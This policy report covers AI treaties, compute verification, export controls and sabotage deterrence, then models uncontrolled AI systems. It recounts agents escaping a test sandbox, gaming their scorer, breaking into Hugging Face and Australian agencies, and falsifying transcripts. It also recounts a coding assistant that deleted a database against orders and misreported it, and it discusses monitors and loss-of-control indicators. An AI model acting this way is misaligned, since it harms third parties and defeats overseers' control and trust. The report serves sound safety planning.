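The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a less restrictive deal called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They let AI advance under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

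*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide. The project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to sites that the other could audit.

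Suppose a country hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips and used them for a secret military project. By the square-root rule, the project would do research about 12% as fast as one that used all the country's chips, so it would need about eight years to do a year's work. The rule may not hold for such a small fraction, but the result is not far from the Plan A team's own estimate that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

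Plan A would also require companies to publish all their AI research. That would help safety researchers and let outsiders see what each company was doing, but it would give a secret project every new idea. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication would probably lead someone to a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reply was that Plan A tries to slow such progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

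MIRI's treaty and Plan A rest on different expectations about how long an agreement can last. Alexander thinks a deal that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine disrupted it, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to solve the safety problem within about a decade. Scher and colleagues think a decade may not be enough and would prefer a treaty that could last longer.

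The collapse of a deal could leave everyone worse off than before, because countries that had kept building data centres would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, he thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

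### What inspectors could check now

Both plans depend on each side being able to catch the other cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and find any hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these fairly soon, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small and loyal team. A determined state could probably get around the technical sources.

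MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices on the cables would record the traffic between chips, and the data centre's owner would commit to the record so that nobody could change it later. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the recorded work in a sealed environment to see, for example, whether the chips had been training a model or only running one. If 1% of that work broke the rules, a sample of 300 items would have a 95% chance of including some of it. But sampling cannot catch work that the devices never recorded. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved engineering problems, including whether factories could make enough devices that can handle the traffic.

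Showing that chips only run approved models would be easier than checking that a training run stays within agreed limits. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that Plan A would begin with the easier task, but warns against relying on it alone. Alexander thinks the necessary tools could be ready in one to two years. Until then, a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). David says he is not an expert, but his conclusion agrees with RAND's assessment of the technical methods.

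| What to check | How | State of the methods in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Sales records, power use, visits | Usable for large sites, weak for small hidden ones |
| Activity in known data centres | Intercepted data, sensors, chip features | Not ready for use between rivals |
| Size of a training run | Accounting for all computation, reruns of samples | Not ready for use between rivals |
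| Internal use of new models | Company logs, embedded evaluators | In early use, but depends on company cooperation |
| Secret research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Available, with unknown reliability |

Visits can begin as soon as a government allows them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contrasts them with chips that report their own location, which would need new technology but less access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic than RAND. It includes the location of compute, and how that compute is divided between training and use, in what can be verified now or in the near future.

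An agreement that covered only training would miss what companies do with models they have not released. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a developer of verification tools, suggests checking that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed agreed tests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips by purpose. In its example, pacing cuts the share of compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. By the square-root rule, that would slow this research to about 55% of its previous speed.

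Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would not withstand the pressure to cheat, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, and its research would be 14% faster than it appeared. That error seems tolerable, because most of the slowdown would remain.

Some proposals would let inspectors stop a violation as well as detect it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip to block its use without a valid licence. Whoever controlled the licences could also use them for blackmail, which would make China and the United States reluctant to depend on each other's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to block chips.

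### The September summit and Chinese suspicions

At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not agree to limit AI development. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should remain "under human control". The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

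These are modest results, but Scher and colleagues also expect a treaty to start with transparency and confidence-building. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that Plan A is politically realistic but supports smaller steps, such as having the two countries notify each other of important developments and agree on tests for specific catastrophic abilities. These steps would not slow either country, but they might make a later agreement easier to negotiate.

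Chinese commentators are suspicious of American calls for pacing. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted to stop their competitors from closing the gap: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, described talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

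They have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would slow China in particular. But Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, although OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. The article is better evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to see published than of what they would accept in private talks.

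Alexander argues that China might welcome a deal because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This argument depends on China expecting to stay behind. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap has narrowed to 2.7%. If Chinese leaders trust such figures more than the estimates of a lead of several months, they may expect to catch up without a deal.

### Export controls

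Export controls do not need the rival's consent. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and both the United States and its allies restrict sales of the machines used to make them. Restricting chips limits how much compute a rival can add in the near future, while restricting the machines slows the growth of the rival's own chip industry, which could otherwise make the chip controls useless.

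The second ban is easier to enforce because one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in December 2025 that China was struggling to make advanced chips at scale without these machines. He said China had a commanding advantage in electricity and plenty of talent, so chips were the most important factor the United States could control.

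According to Chhabra, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many. That would make Chinese output roughly a quarter of 1% of the American-designed total. Anthropic is an interested party. The Hudson Institute's figure for Huawei is several times higher, at 1% to 2%, but still very small.

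China can still obtain foreign chips when American policy permits sales, or through smuggling when it does not. Because smuggling is covert, any estimate of China's total compute is uncertain. American export policy has also been unstable. Chhabra praised the Trump administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China and urged it to block the slightly older H200 as well. Less than a week later, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In September 2026 Amodei was still asking for stronger controls. That month the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, which postponed decisions on technology restrictions to the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

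If the Chinese laboratory in Parrack's comparison doubled its compute, the American laboratory's lead in research speed would shrink from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times by the square-root rule. Export controls can limit a rival's access to chips, but the rival can still use published methods and distillation, so controls slow it without stopping it.

One objection to export controls is that they make the race worse, because they give China a reason to develop its own chips and make an American proposal for mutual restraint look like another attempt to hold China back. Zhou Mi, a researcher quoted by Qi, says the thinking behind such controls splits the global supply chain and makes cooperation harder. China has already imposed export controls of its own, restricting rare earths in response to American tariffs.

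Chhabra replies, in effect, that China would seek independence anyway, and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. The history partly supports him, because China had been investing heavily in its own chips for about a decade when the United States imposed its broad controls in 2022. But the controls may have strengthened that effort by making it more urgent.

Export controls could help or hinder an agreement. They limit the number of chips inspectors would have to find in China. But if they help create a separate Chinese supply chain, foreign inspectors will know less about where its chips go. The United States could also offer to loosen the controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how China used imported chips, narrower rules might replace sweeping bans. The United States would then be sharing technology in return for restraint, much as the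 leader does in Stafford and Trager's pact. Chhabra would probably reject such a trade, because he does not believe that China's government wants lasting interdependence.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could restrain one another through the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, so a state that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

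The rivals can escalate their response in steps, beginning with espionage to learn how far the project has got. They might then use covert cyberattacks to disrupt it, and later more open attacks on its data centres or power supply. Physical strikes on data centres are the last resort. The idea requires no treaty or trust, but the threat has to be believable at every step.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, describes the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. The comparison fails on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to prevent a rival from achieving dominance. A government therefore has to decide whether the rival is close to dominance while still uncertain.

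That uncertainty can make false alarms common. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to dominance. Its intelligence services would notice a real breakthrough 90% of the time, but would also raise the alarm 10% of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance of a real breakthrough is 32%. If the government considers being dominated five times as bad as the conflict that a strike would cause, it will strike whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 20%. It would therefore strike after this alarm, although about two in three alarms are false.

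It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance, because AI companies continually improve their models and sell them to ordinary customers, and work that might lead to dominance looks much like this normal business. If the red line is vague, one side may be tempted to edge forward and the other to strike too soon, but a developer could use a very precise one to work out how far it can go and how to disguise further progress.

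A government has a reason to strike early, because if it waits for better evidence it may find the project finished, better defended or spread over more sites. In Root's RAND model, the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. A strike might also gain little time, because it would leave copies of the AI model and the developers' knowledge intact.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, states face the danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They propose to make it safer by telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate, separating destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, and building data centres away from cities. They also favour greater transparency, including inspections.

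These proposals address the unclear red lines and some of the danger to civilians. The claim that MAIM already exists is less convincing. Governments can probably sabotage one another's AI projects, but they may not be willing to risk war with a nuclear power to do so, and their rivals may not expect them to. MAIM also conflicts with better security at AI companies, because measures that stop a rival from stealing model weights also stop its spies from seeing how far a project has got. That could leave the rival more frightened and more likely to misjudge the project's progress.

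Plan A includes a promise to destroy new data centres if the deal fails, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman argues that making data centres deliberately vulnerable could encourage pre-emptive attacks or lead a government to destroy them in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because enough weapons can survive a first strike to retaliate, but a government that expects to lose its data centres may feel pressure to use them quickly.

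Sabotage would be less prone to error as a treaty's last resort than as a substitute for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a project that broke the rules, but only after measures such as diplomacy and sanctions. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would give everyone the same red line, and its inspections would provide better evidence than espionage alone. If inspections cut the false alarm rate in the example from 10% to 1%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 32% to 83%.

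## Modelling an uncontrolled AI system released by a rival

Treaties, export controls and threats of sabotage can all fail, and a rival may also lose control of an AI system that it never meant to release. A government or company that wants to prepare for this needs a threat model, which describes possible attackers, their capabilities and their resources. The system's developer can fill in much of this from its own records, but planners elsewhere lack those records and may have to act before anyone knows whose system it is.

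### What a planner has to estimate

| Input | What it decides | What an outsider can know |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: accident, deliberate release, theft or altered open weights | Whether anyone can switch the system off | Often nothing at first |
| Abilities | Which defences would hold | A good deal for public models, little for unreleased ones |
| Access to compute and money | How many copies can run, and for how long | Some of it, with help from cloud companies and banks |
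| Aims | Likely targets, and whether the system will resist removal | Only guesses based on its behaviour |
| Speed of spread | How much time there is to respond | A rough minimum, based on the copies that defenders find |
| Whether the builder helps, hides or denies | Whether the missing facts arrive in time | Little until the builder responds |

The system's origin affects most of the other inputs. If the builder released it by accident, the builder can often shut it down and usually wants to. If a thief has taken the weights, the builder can shut down only its own copies. If somebody strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sets it loose, the company that trained it may know no more about the release than the victims do.

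If a government deliberately releases an AI system and still directs it, it has used a weapon, and other governments can threaten or bargain with that government as they would after any other attack. If nobody directs the system, a deal with the government that released it will not stop the system, although that government may have information that helps.

The abilities of open-weight models are the easiest to judge because anyone can test them before an incident, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Closed models are harder to judge, and tests of the public version can be misleading. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the same size as the public GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups. The company also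 said, in a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A planner who had tested only ChatGPT could therefore have badly underestimated OpenAI's internal models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were another party's AI system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what they were doing. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

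OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

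Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this aim, because it saw an intruder taking credentials, internal data and private code, as a spy or a criminal might. The aim was not easy to establish from inside OpenAI either. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out larger, better-hidden ones.

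OpenAI was slow to realise what was happening. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, they closed the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and in under 13 hours went from controlling one small part of its systems to administrator access across several groups of machines.

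Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files until 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

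Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack quickly and without help, but took another week to learn whose agents were responsible. Confirming the answer required records from both companies. The delay also shows that "helps, hides or denies" leaves out the possibility that the builder doesn't know. If a planner asks a foreign developer whether an attack came from its models, the developer may honestly say no and be wrong.

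The agents had also reached other organisations. They stored files in an account at a service that OpenAI does not name, and launched part of their attack on Hugging Face from a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the company's platform was not compromised and that the customer had left the machine open to anyone on the internet. Part of the attack therefore appeared to come from a bystander, and a victim that struck back at the visible source would have attacked that bystander.

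The builder's products did not help at first either. According to Defense One, Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's tools, but the safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A defender that relies on a single foreign supplier could be left without tools during an incident, even if the supplier means well.

### What OpenAI told Australia

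Australia's experience was worse because its agencies did not know they had been victims. In June, an OpenAI agent had to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the agent could not find the figures, it broke into a statistics service run by Medicare, the public health insurer. OpenAI later named three other public bodies whose systems its agents had accessed.

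| Organisation | When the agents were active | Who discovered it | When OpenAI told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics service | 19 June | OpenAI | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | June | OpenAI | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | OpenAI | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | OpenAI | 24 September |

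OpenAI found the Australian cases when it reviewed billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs at the agency that runs Medicare's services. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

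In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. But the email still seems to have been incomplete. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, whereas Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials. The list of affected sites also kept growing, and *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth by October. An earlier warning would have been more useful to the agencies, even with gaps, because the later one had gaps too.

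Australian officials did know about the general danger. On 24 July, seven weeks before OpenAI told Australia about its own systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice on the Hugging Face attack. But the advice was general, so an agency could not use it to work out which of its machines to check.

OpenAI's conduct varied within a single summer. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and then let in outside investigators. But it kept quiet for weeks about another group of agents that had taken over a German wiki site, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Modelling the builder's conduct as a delay therefore makes more sense than labelling a company helpful or secretive. The delay is the time the builder takes to notice plus the time it takes to tell the victim.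 In the Medicare case, noticing took nearly eight weeks and telling the victim took about four weeks.

These figures come from one company that faced press coverage, customers and a parliamentary inquiry, so they are probably optimistic for a secret military laboratory. The builder never denied responsibility in these cases once it had the evidence, so these cases don't show how long a victim would need to establish the facts if the builder lied. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September could shorten the second part of the delay between their countries, but only if the builder's government knows what happened and is willing to say so.

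### The UK test and the problem of many runs

In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute detected the behaviour on 28 July and had made it public by 6 August.

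Anthropic had built the model but was not running it. If the maintainer had somehow traced the code to Mythos 5 and called Anthropic, the company might have known nothing, because the institute held the records. Asking whose system it is can therefore mean asking who trained the model or who operated it, and with open-weight models the answers will often differ.

About 8% of the runs went wrong. If runs were independent, a tester who repeated the challenge 20 times would have an 82% chance of at least one such incident. That rate applies to one task and depends largely on one model, so it is weak evidence about AI agents in general. But companies now run agents so many times that even very rare behaviour matters. Behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would occur about a thousand times in a billion.

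The incidents also show that it is hard to predict what a system will do from what it has been told or what it says. Anthropic found four other cases in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up let it reach the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the UK institute replayed its own scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A planner should therefore give little weight to a builder's assurance that its model has good values, even if the builder believes it.

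### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts incidents by how bad they are and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and grouped them into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
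- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost, but not impossible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The victim's own security staff can take charge of a Deviation, but a Bounded loss of control needs a national government that can order other organisations to act. The attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare were probably Deviations. A Strict case leaves nobody able to respond, so money spent on that danger has to go to prevention.

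Outsiders will find it hard to apply the degrees early on. A system's persistence becomes clear only when somebody tries to remove it, and a Bounded case may look like a Deviation for its first week. A plan should therefore state what would shift responsibility for an incident from the victim's staff to the government, such as copies of the system returning after defenders have removed them.

Apollo also proposes three things that people can control without knowing exactly what a model can do: its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances (the actions its tools and surroundings make possible), and its permissions (what it has authority to do). Apollo prefers these to an approach based on abilities because methods for measuring abilities and tendencies are still immature.

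A planner cannot set any of the three for a rival's AI system, but it can decide what an unknown agent could do inside the planner's own networks, which would have mattered in 2026. Stanciuc reports that an agent got into the New South Wales crime bureau with login credentials from a public map, and that agents in Victoria used a key that someone had left in the open. The agencies could have closed both routes without knowing anything about OpenAI. A planner should also ask which of its own AI systems have wide permissions, because an outside system might trick or take over one of them.

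Apollo's long-term worry is a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a Bounded or Strict event. Society could enter this state because people give AI systems too much authority or because the systems take it. Apollo advises avoiding or delaying the state for as long as possible. But in an AI race, one country's decisions can put every other country in a state of vulnerability. A planner who cannot prevent that has to fund defences before any incident occurs.

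### Gruetzemacher's distinctions

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a loss of control occurs only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack does not meet this definition, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down. The 2026 incidents are therefore much better evidence about how a loss of control might begin than about what would happen later.

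Planners should fund different measures depending on whether regaining control of the system would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". A country needs a plan for containing the system, removing it and recovering if control can be regained, but only measures taken beforehand can help if it cannot. Gruetzemacher hopes that these measures can make it possible, though still costly, to regain control in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. One example is a physical switch, under human control, that can shut down energy infrastructure whatever an AI system has done to the software.

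Gruetzemacher then separates accidental incidents from "adversarial" ones, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. An accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact, as when many agents start to coordinate faster than people can follow. Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Governments could install these now with little political difficulty. Officials would have to authorise the steps taken against an adversarial system and escalate them as it adapts, so somebody has to decide in advance who has that authority.

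"Hostile" here describes the AI system, not the country it came from. A friendly company could release a hostile system by accident, and a system released by a hostile government might only be malfunctioning. A planner who confuses the two might threaten a government that is as frightened as everyone else, or wait for an apparent malfunction to stop by itself while the system is hiding.

The Hugging Face attack has features of both categories. The agents' coordination matches one of Gruetzemacher's accidental examples, and they were pursuing a good score rather than freedom from human control. Yet they found a new way out three days after OpenAI closed the old one. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left by the earlier ones to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Gruetzemacher expects accidental cases to end once someone breaks the links that drive them,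 but these agents adapted as an adversary would. Planners should install automatic circuit-breakers but not assume that an accidental incident is over once they have tripped.

Gruetzemacher also ranks responses in three classes, from isolating a single system to shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects. A mistake about the system matters more in each higher class, so outsiders need better evidence before using a response from it. Gruetzemacher thinks an uncontrolled system would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. A planner can go through this list to estimate what the system could survive on, though only some of these may be enough for it to survive in one region.

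The framework leaves out detection, verification and relations between states, which are the hardest problems when a rival built the system. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even if detection is poor. That seems right for measures such as backups, which do no harm if the alarm is false, but it is harder to accept for shutting down a national network.

### How fast copies might spread

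A simple model helps show why delays matter. Suppose an uncontrolled system starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every two days. After *t* days there are 2^(t/2) copies, so if the system goes unnoticed for 20 days, there will be 1,024. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Days before anyone notices | Doubling every 2 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
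|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 7 | 2 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 20 | 2 |
| 83 (the time until OpenAI's email about Medicare) | About 3 trillion | About 3,700 | 7 |

The system could not reach three trillion copies, because it would run out of compute first. If each copy needed eight AI chips and the system could get 10,000 chips, it could run 1,250 copies and would reach that limit in about three weeks. Even with all of the nearly 19 million American and Chinese chips that CSIS counted, it would run out in about six weeks. After the first few weeks, the number of copies therefore depends more on how much compute the system can rent or steal than on its doubling time.

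Growth also stops if defenders remove copies faster than the system makes them. With a two-day doubling time, they would have to remove more than 29% of all copies every day. If they removed 40% a day, they would need about six weeks to get from 1,024 copies down to one.

Defenders may instead be able to remove only a fixed number of copies a day. Suppose they can remove 100. They will win only if they start before day 16, while there are fewer than about 240 copies. Doubling their capacity to 200 a day would extend that deadline by only two days. In this model, learning about the system two days sooner helps as much as doubling capacity, which is a strong reason to pay for detection and for contacts with foreign developers.

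The two-day figure does not come from any measurement. The closest 2026 evidence is the growth of the agents' message board, which went from one participant to more than 50 within hours and to about 1,200 in five days, doubling every 12 hours on average. But OpenAI had launched these agents, and they were joining a conversation rather than copying themselves, so the board's growth shows how quickly agents can start working together once they are running.

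To spread by itself, a system would have to get its weights onto other computers, find enough chips to run them and avoid discovery. The Hugging Face attack suggests that part of this is feasible, because the agents broke into other organisations' machines and used them within hours. However, running a frontier model on somebody else's server takes far more computing power than running a small program there, and a sudden demand for hundreds of chips is easier to notice. A closed model's large weights file would also have to leave the developer's network. An open-weight model does not need this step, and people may choose to run copies for their own reasons. Altered open weights could therefore spread quickly even if the system were poor at copying itself.

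### Which cases to plan for

Planners can't reliably estimate all six inputs, but a few contrasting cases can cover the decisions that matter. The case with the most evidence is an accident at a foreign company that eventually cooperates, which happened several times in 2026. The most useful preparations for it are knowing whom to call, keeping detailed records to compare with the developer's, and having someone check incoming messages at weekends.

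A second case is an altered open-weight model that nobody can recall. There is less direct evidence for this case, but the model's abilities are unusually easy to forecast. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking by the four to seven months AISI gives, today's best closed models are a rough guide to what anyone may be able to download by next summer. Four months is the safer assumption for planning.

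The remaining case is a state laboratory whose government denies everything. Nothing in the 2026 record shows how such an incident would unfold, and the losses could be the largest. Planners should still not design everything around it, because a plan built for a hostile state may be too slow or too secret for the accidents that are already happening. The open-weight case is a better starting point, because a defence that works when there is no builder to ask will also work when the builder lies. If a builder does help, its information can only shorten the incident.

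## Responding to a system that is already loose

People facing an uncontrolled AI system have to detect it, trace its origin, decide how to respond, contain it and repair the damage, whoever built it. These stages overlap. Hugging Face shut its attackers out a week before it learned whose agents they were, and victims can change their passwords without knowing who attacked them. Identifying the source first matters more for drastic measures, because a government that disables a foreign data centre on a wrong guess could start a war over an accident that someone else caused.

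### Noticing it

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to spot threats early. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and watched for them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, propose doing the same for AI. They call a worrying behaviour that might occur an indicator, and a documented case of it an indication. An indication can then trigger a response prepared in advance.

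They list seven indicators. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of who is in a position to see each one, and is not part of their list.

| Indicator | Example of a sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The model behaves well in tests and differently in use | Mainly the builder |
| Manipulation | It singles out vulnerable users and exploits them | Builder, some users |
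| Deception | It misleads people or leaves out key facts | Builder, some users |
| Self-preservation | It hides errors or resists being switched off | Builder or operator |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, copying of data | Operator, victims, cloud companies |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It reaches its target in a new setting by a harmful route | Operator, sometimes victims |
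| Model and behaviour drift | The model changes without any record of the change | Mainly the builder |

Most of these signs appear inside the organisation that builds or runs the system. The main exception is unauthorised resource acquisition, because the system has to take the resources from someone, who may be outside the organisation.

Outsiders may see little of what a system has done, as one of IST's examples shows. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that could pass automatic checks, and falsely said the deletion was irreversible. The user eventually found out, but an outsider looking at the records might have noticed nothing wrong.

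IST also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research and tests. At Level 3, several similar incidents have occurred in ordinary use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents took over other people's machines and falsified records, which suggests Level 4, but they did it during a test. Although the scale treats tests as the safer setting, several of the worst incidents in 2026 began in tests that turned out to have a route to the internet. Whether a system can reach outsiders now seems a better guide to the danger than what its operator was using it for.

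Outsiders mostly have to rely on victims to notice an intrusion. Of the five organisations in the earlier table of OpenAI's intrusions, only Hugging Face noticed by itself. If each victim had a one in five chance of noticing, and a system broke into ten organisations, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them noticed. The others would benefit only if they were told what to look for. Sharing reports between victims may therefore improve detection as much as better monitoring at each of them.

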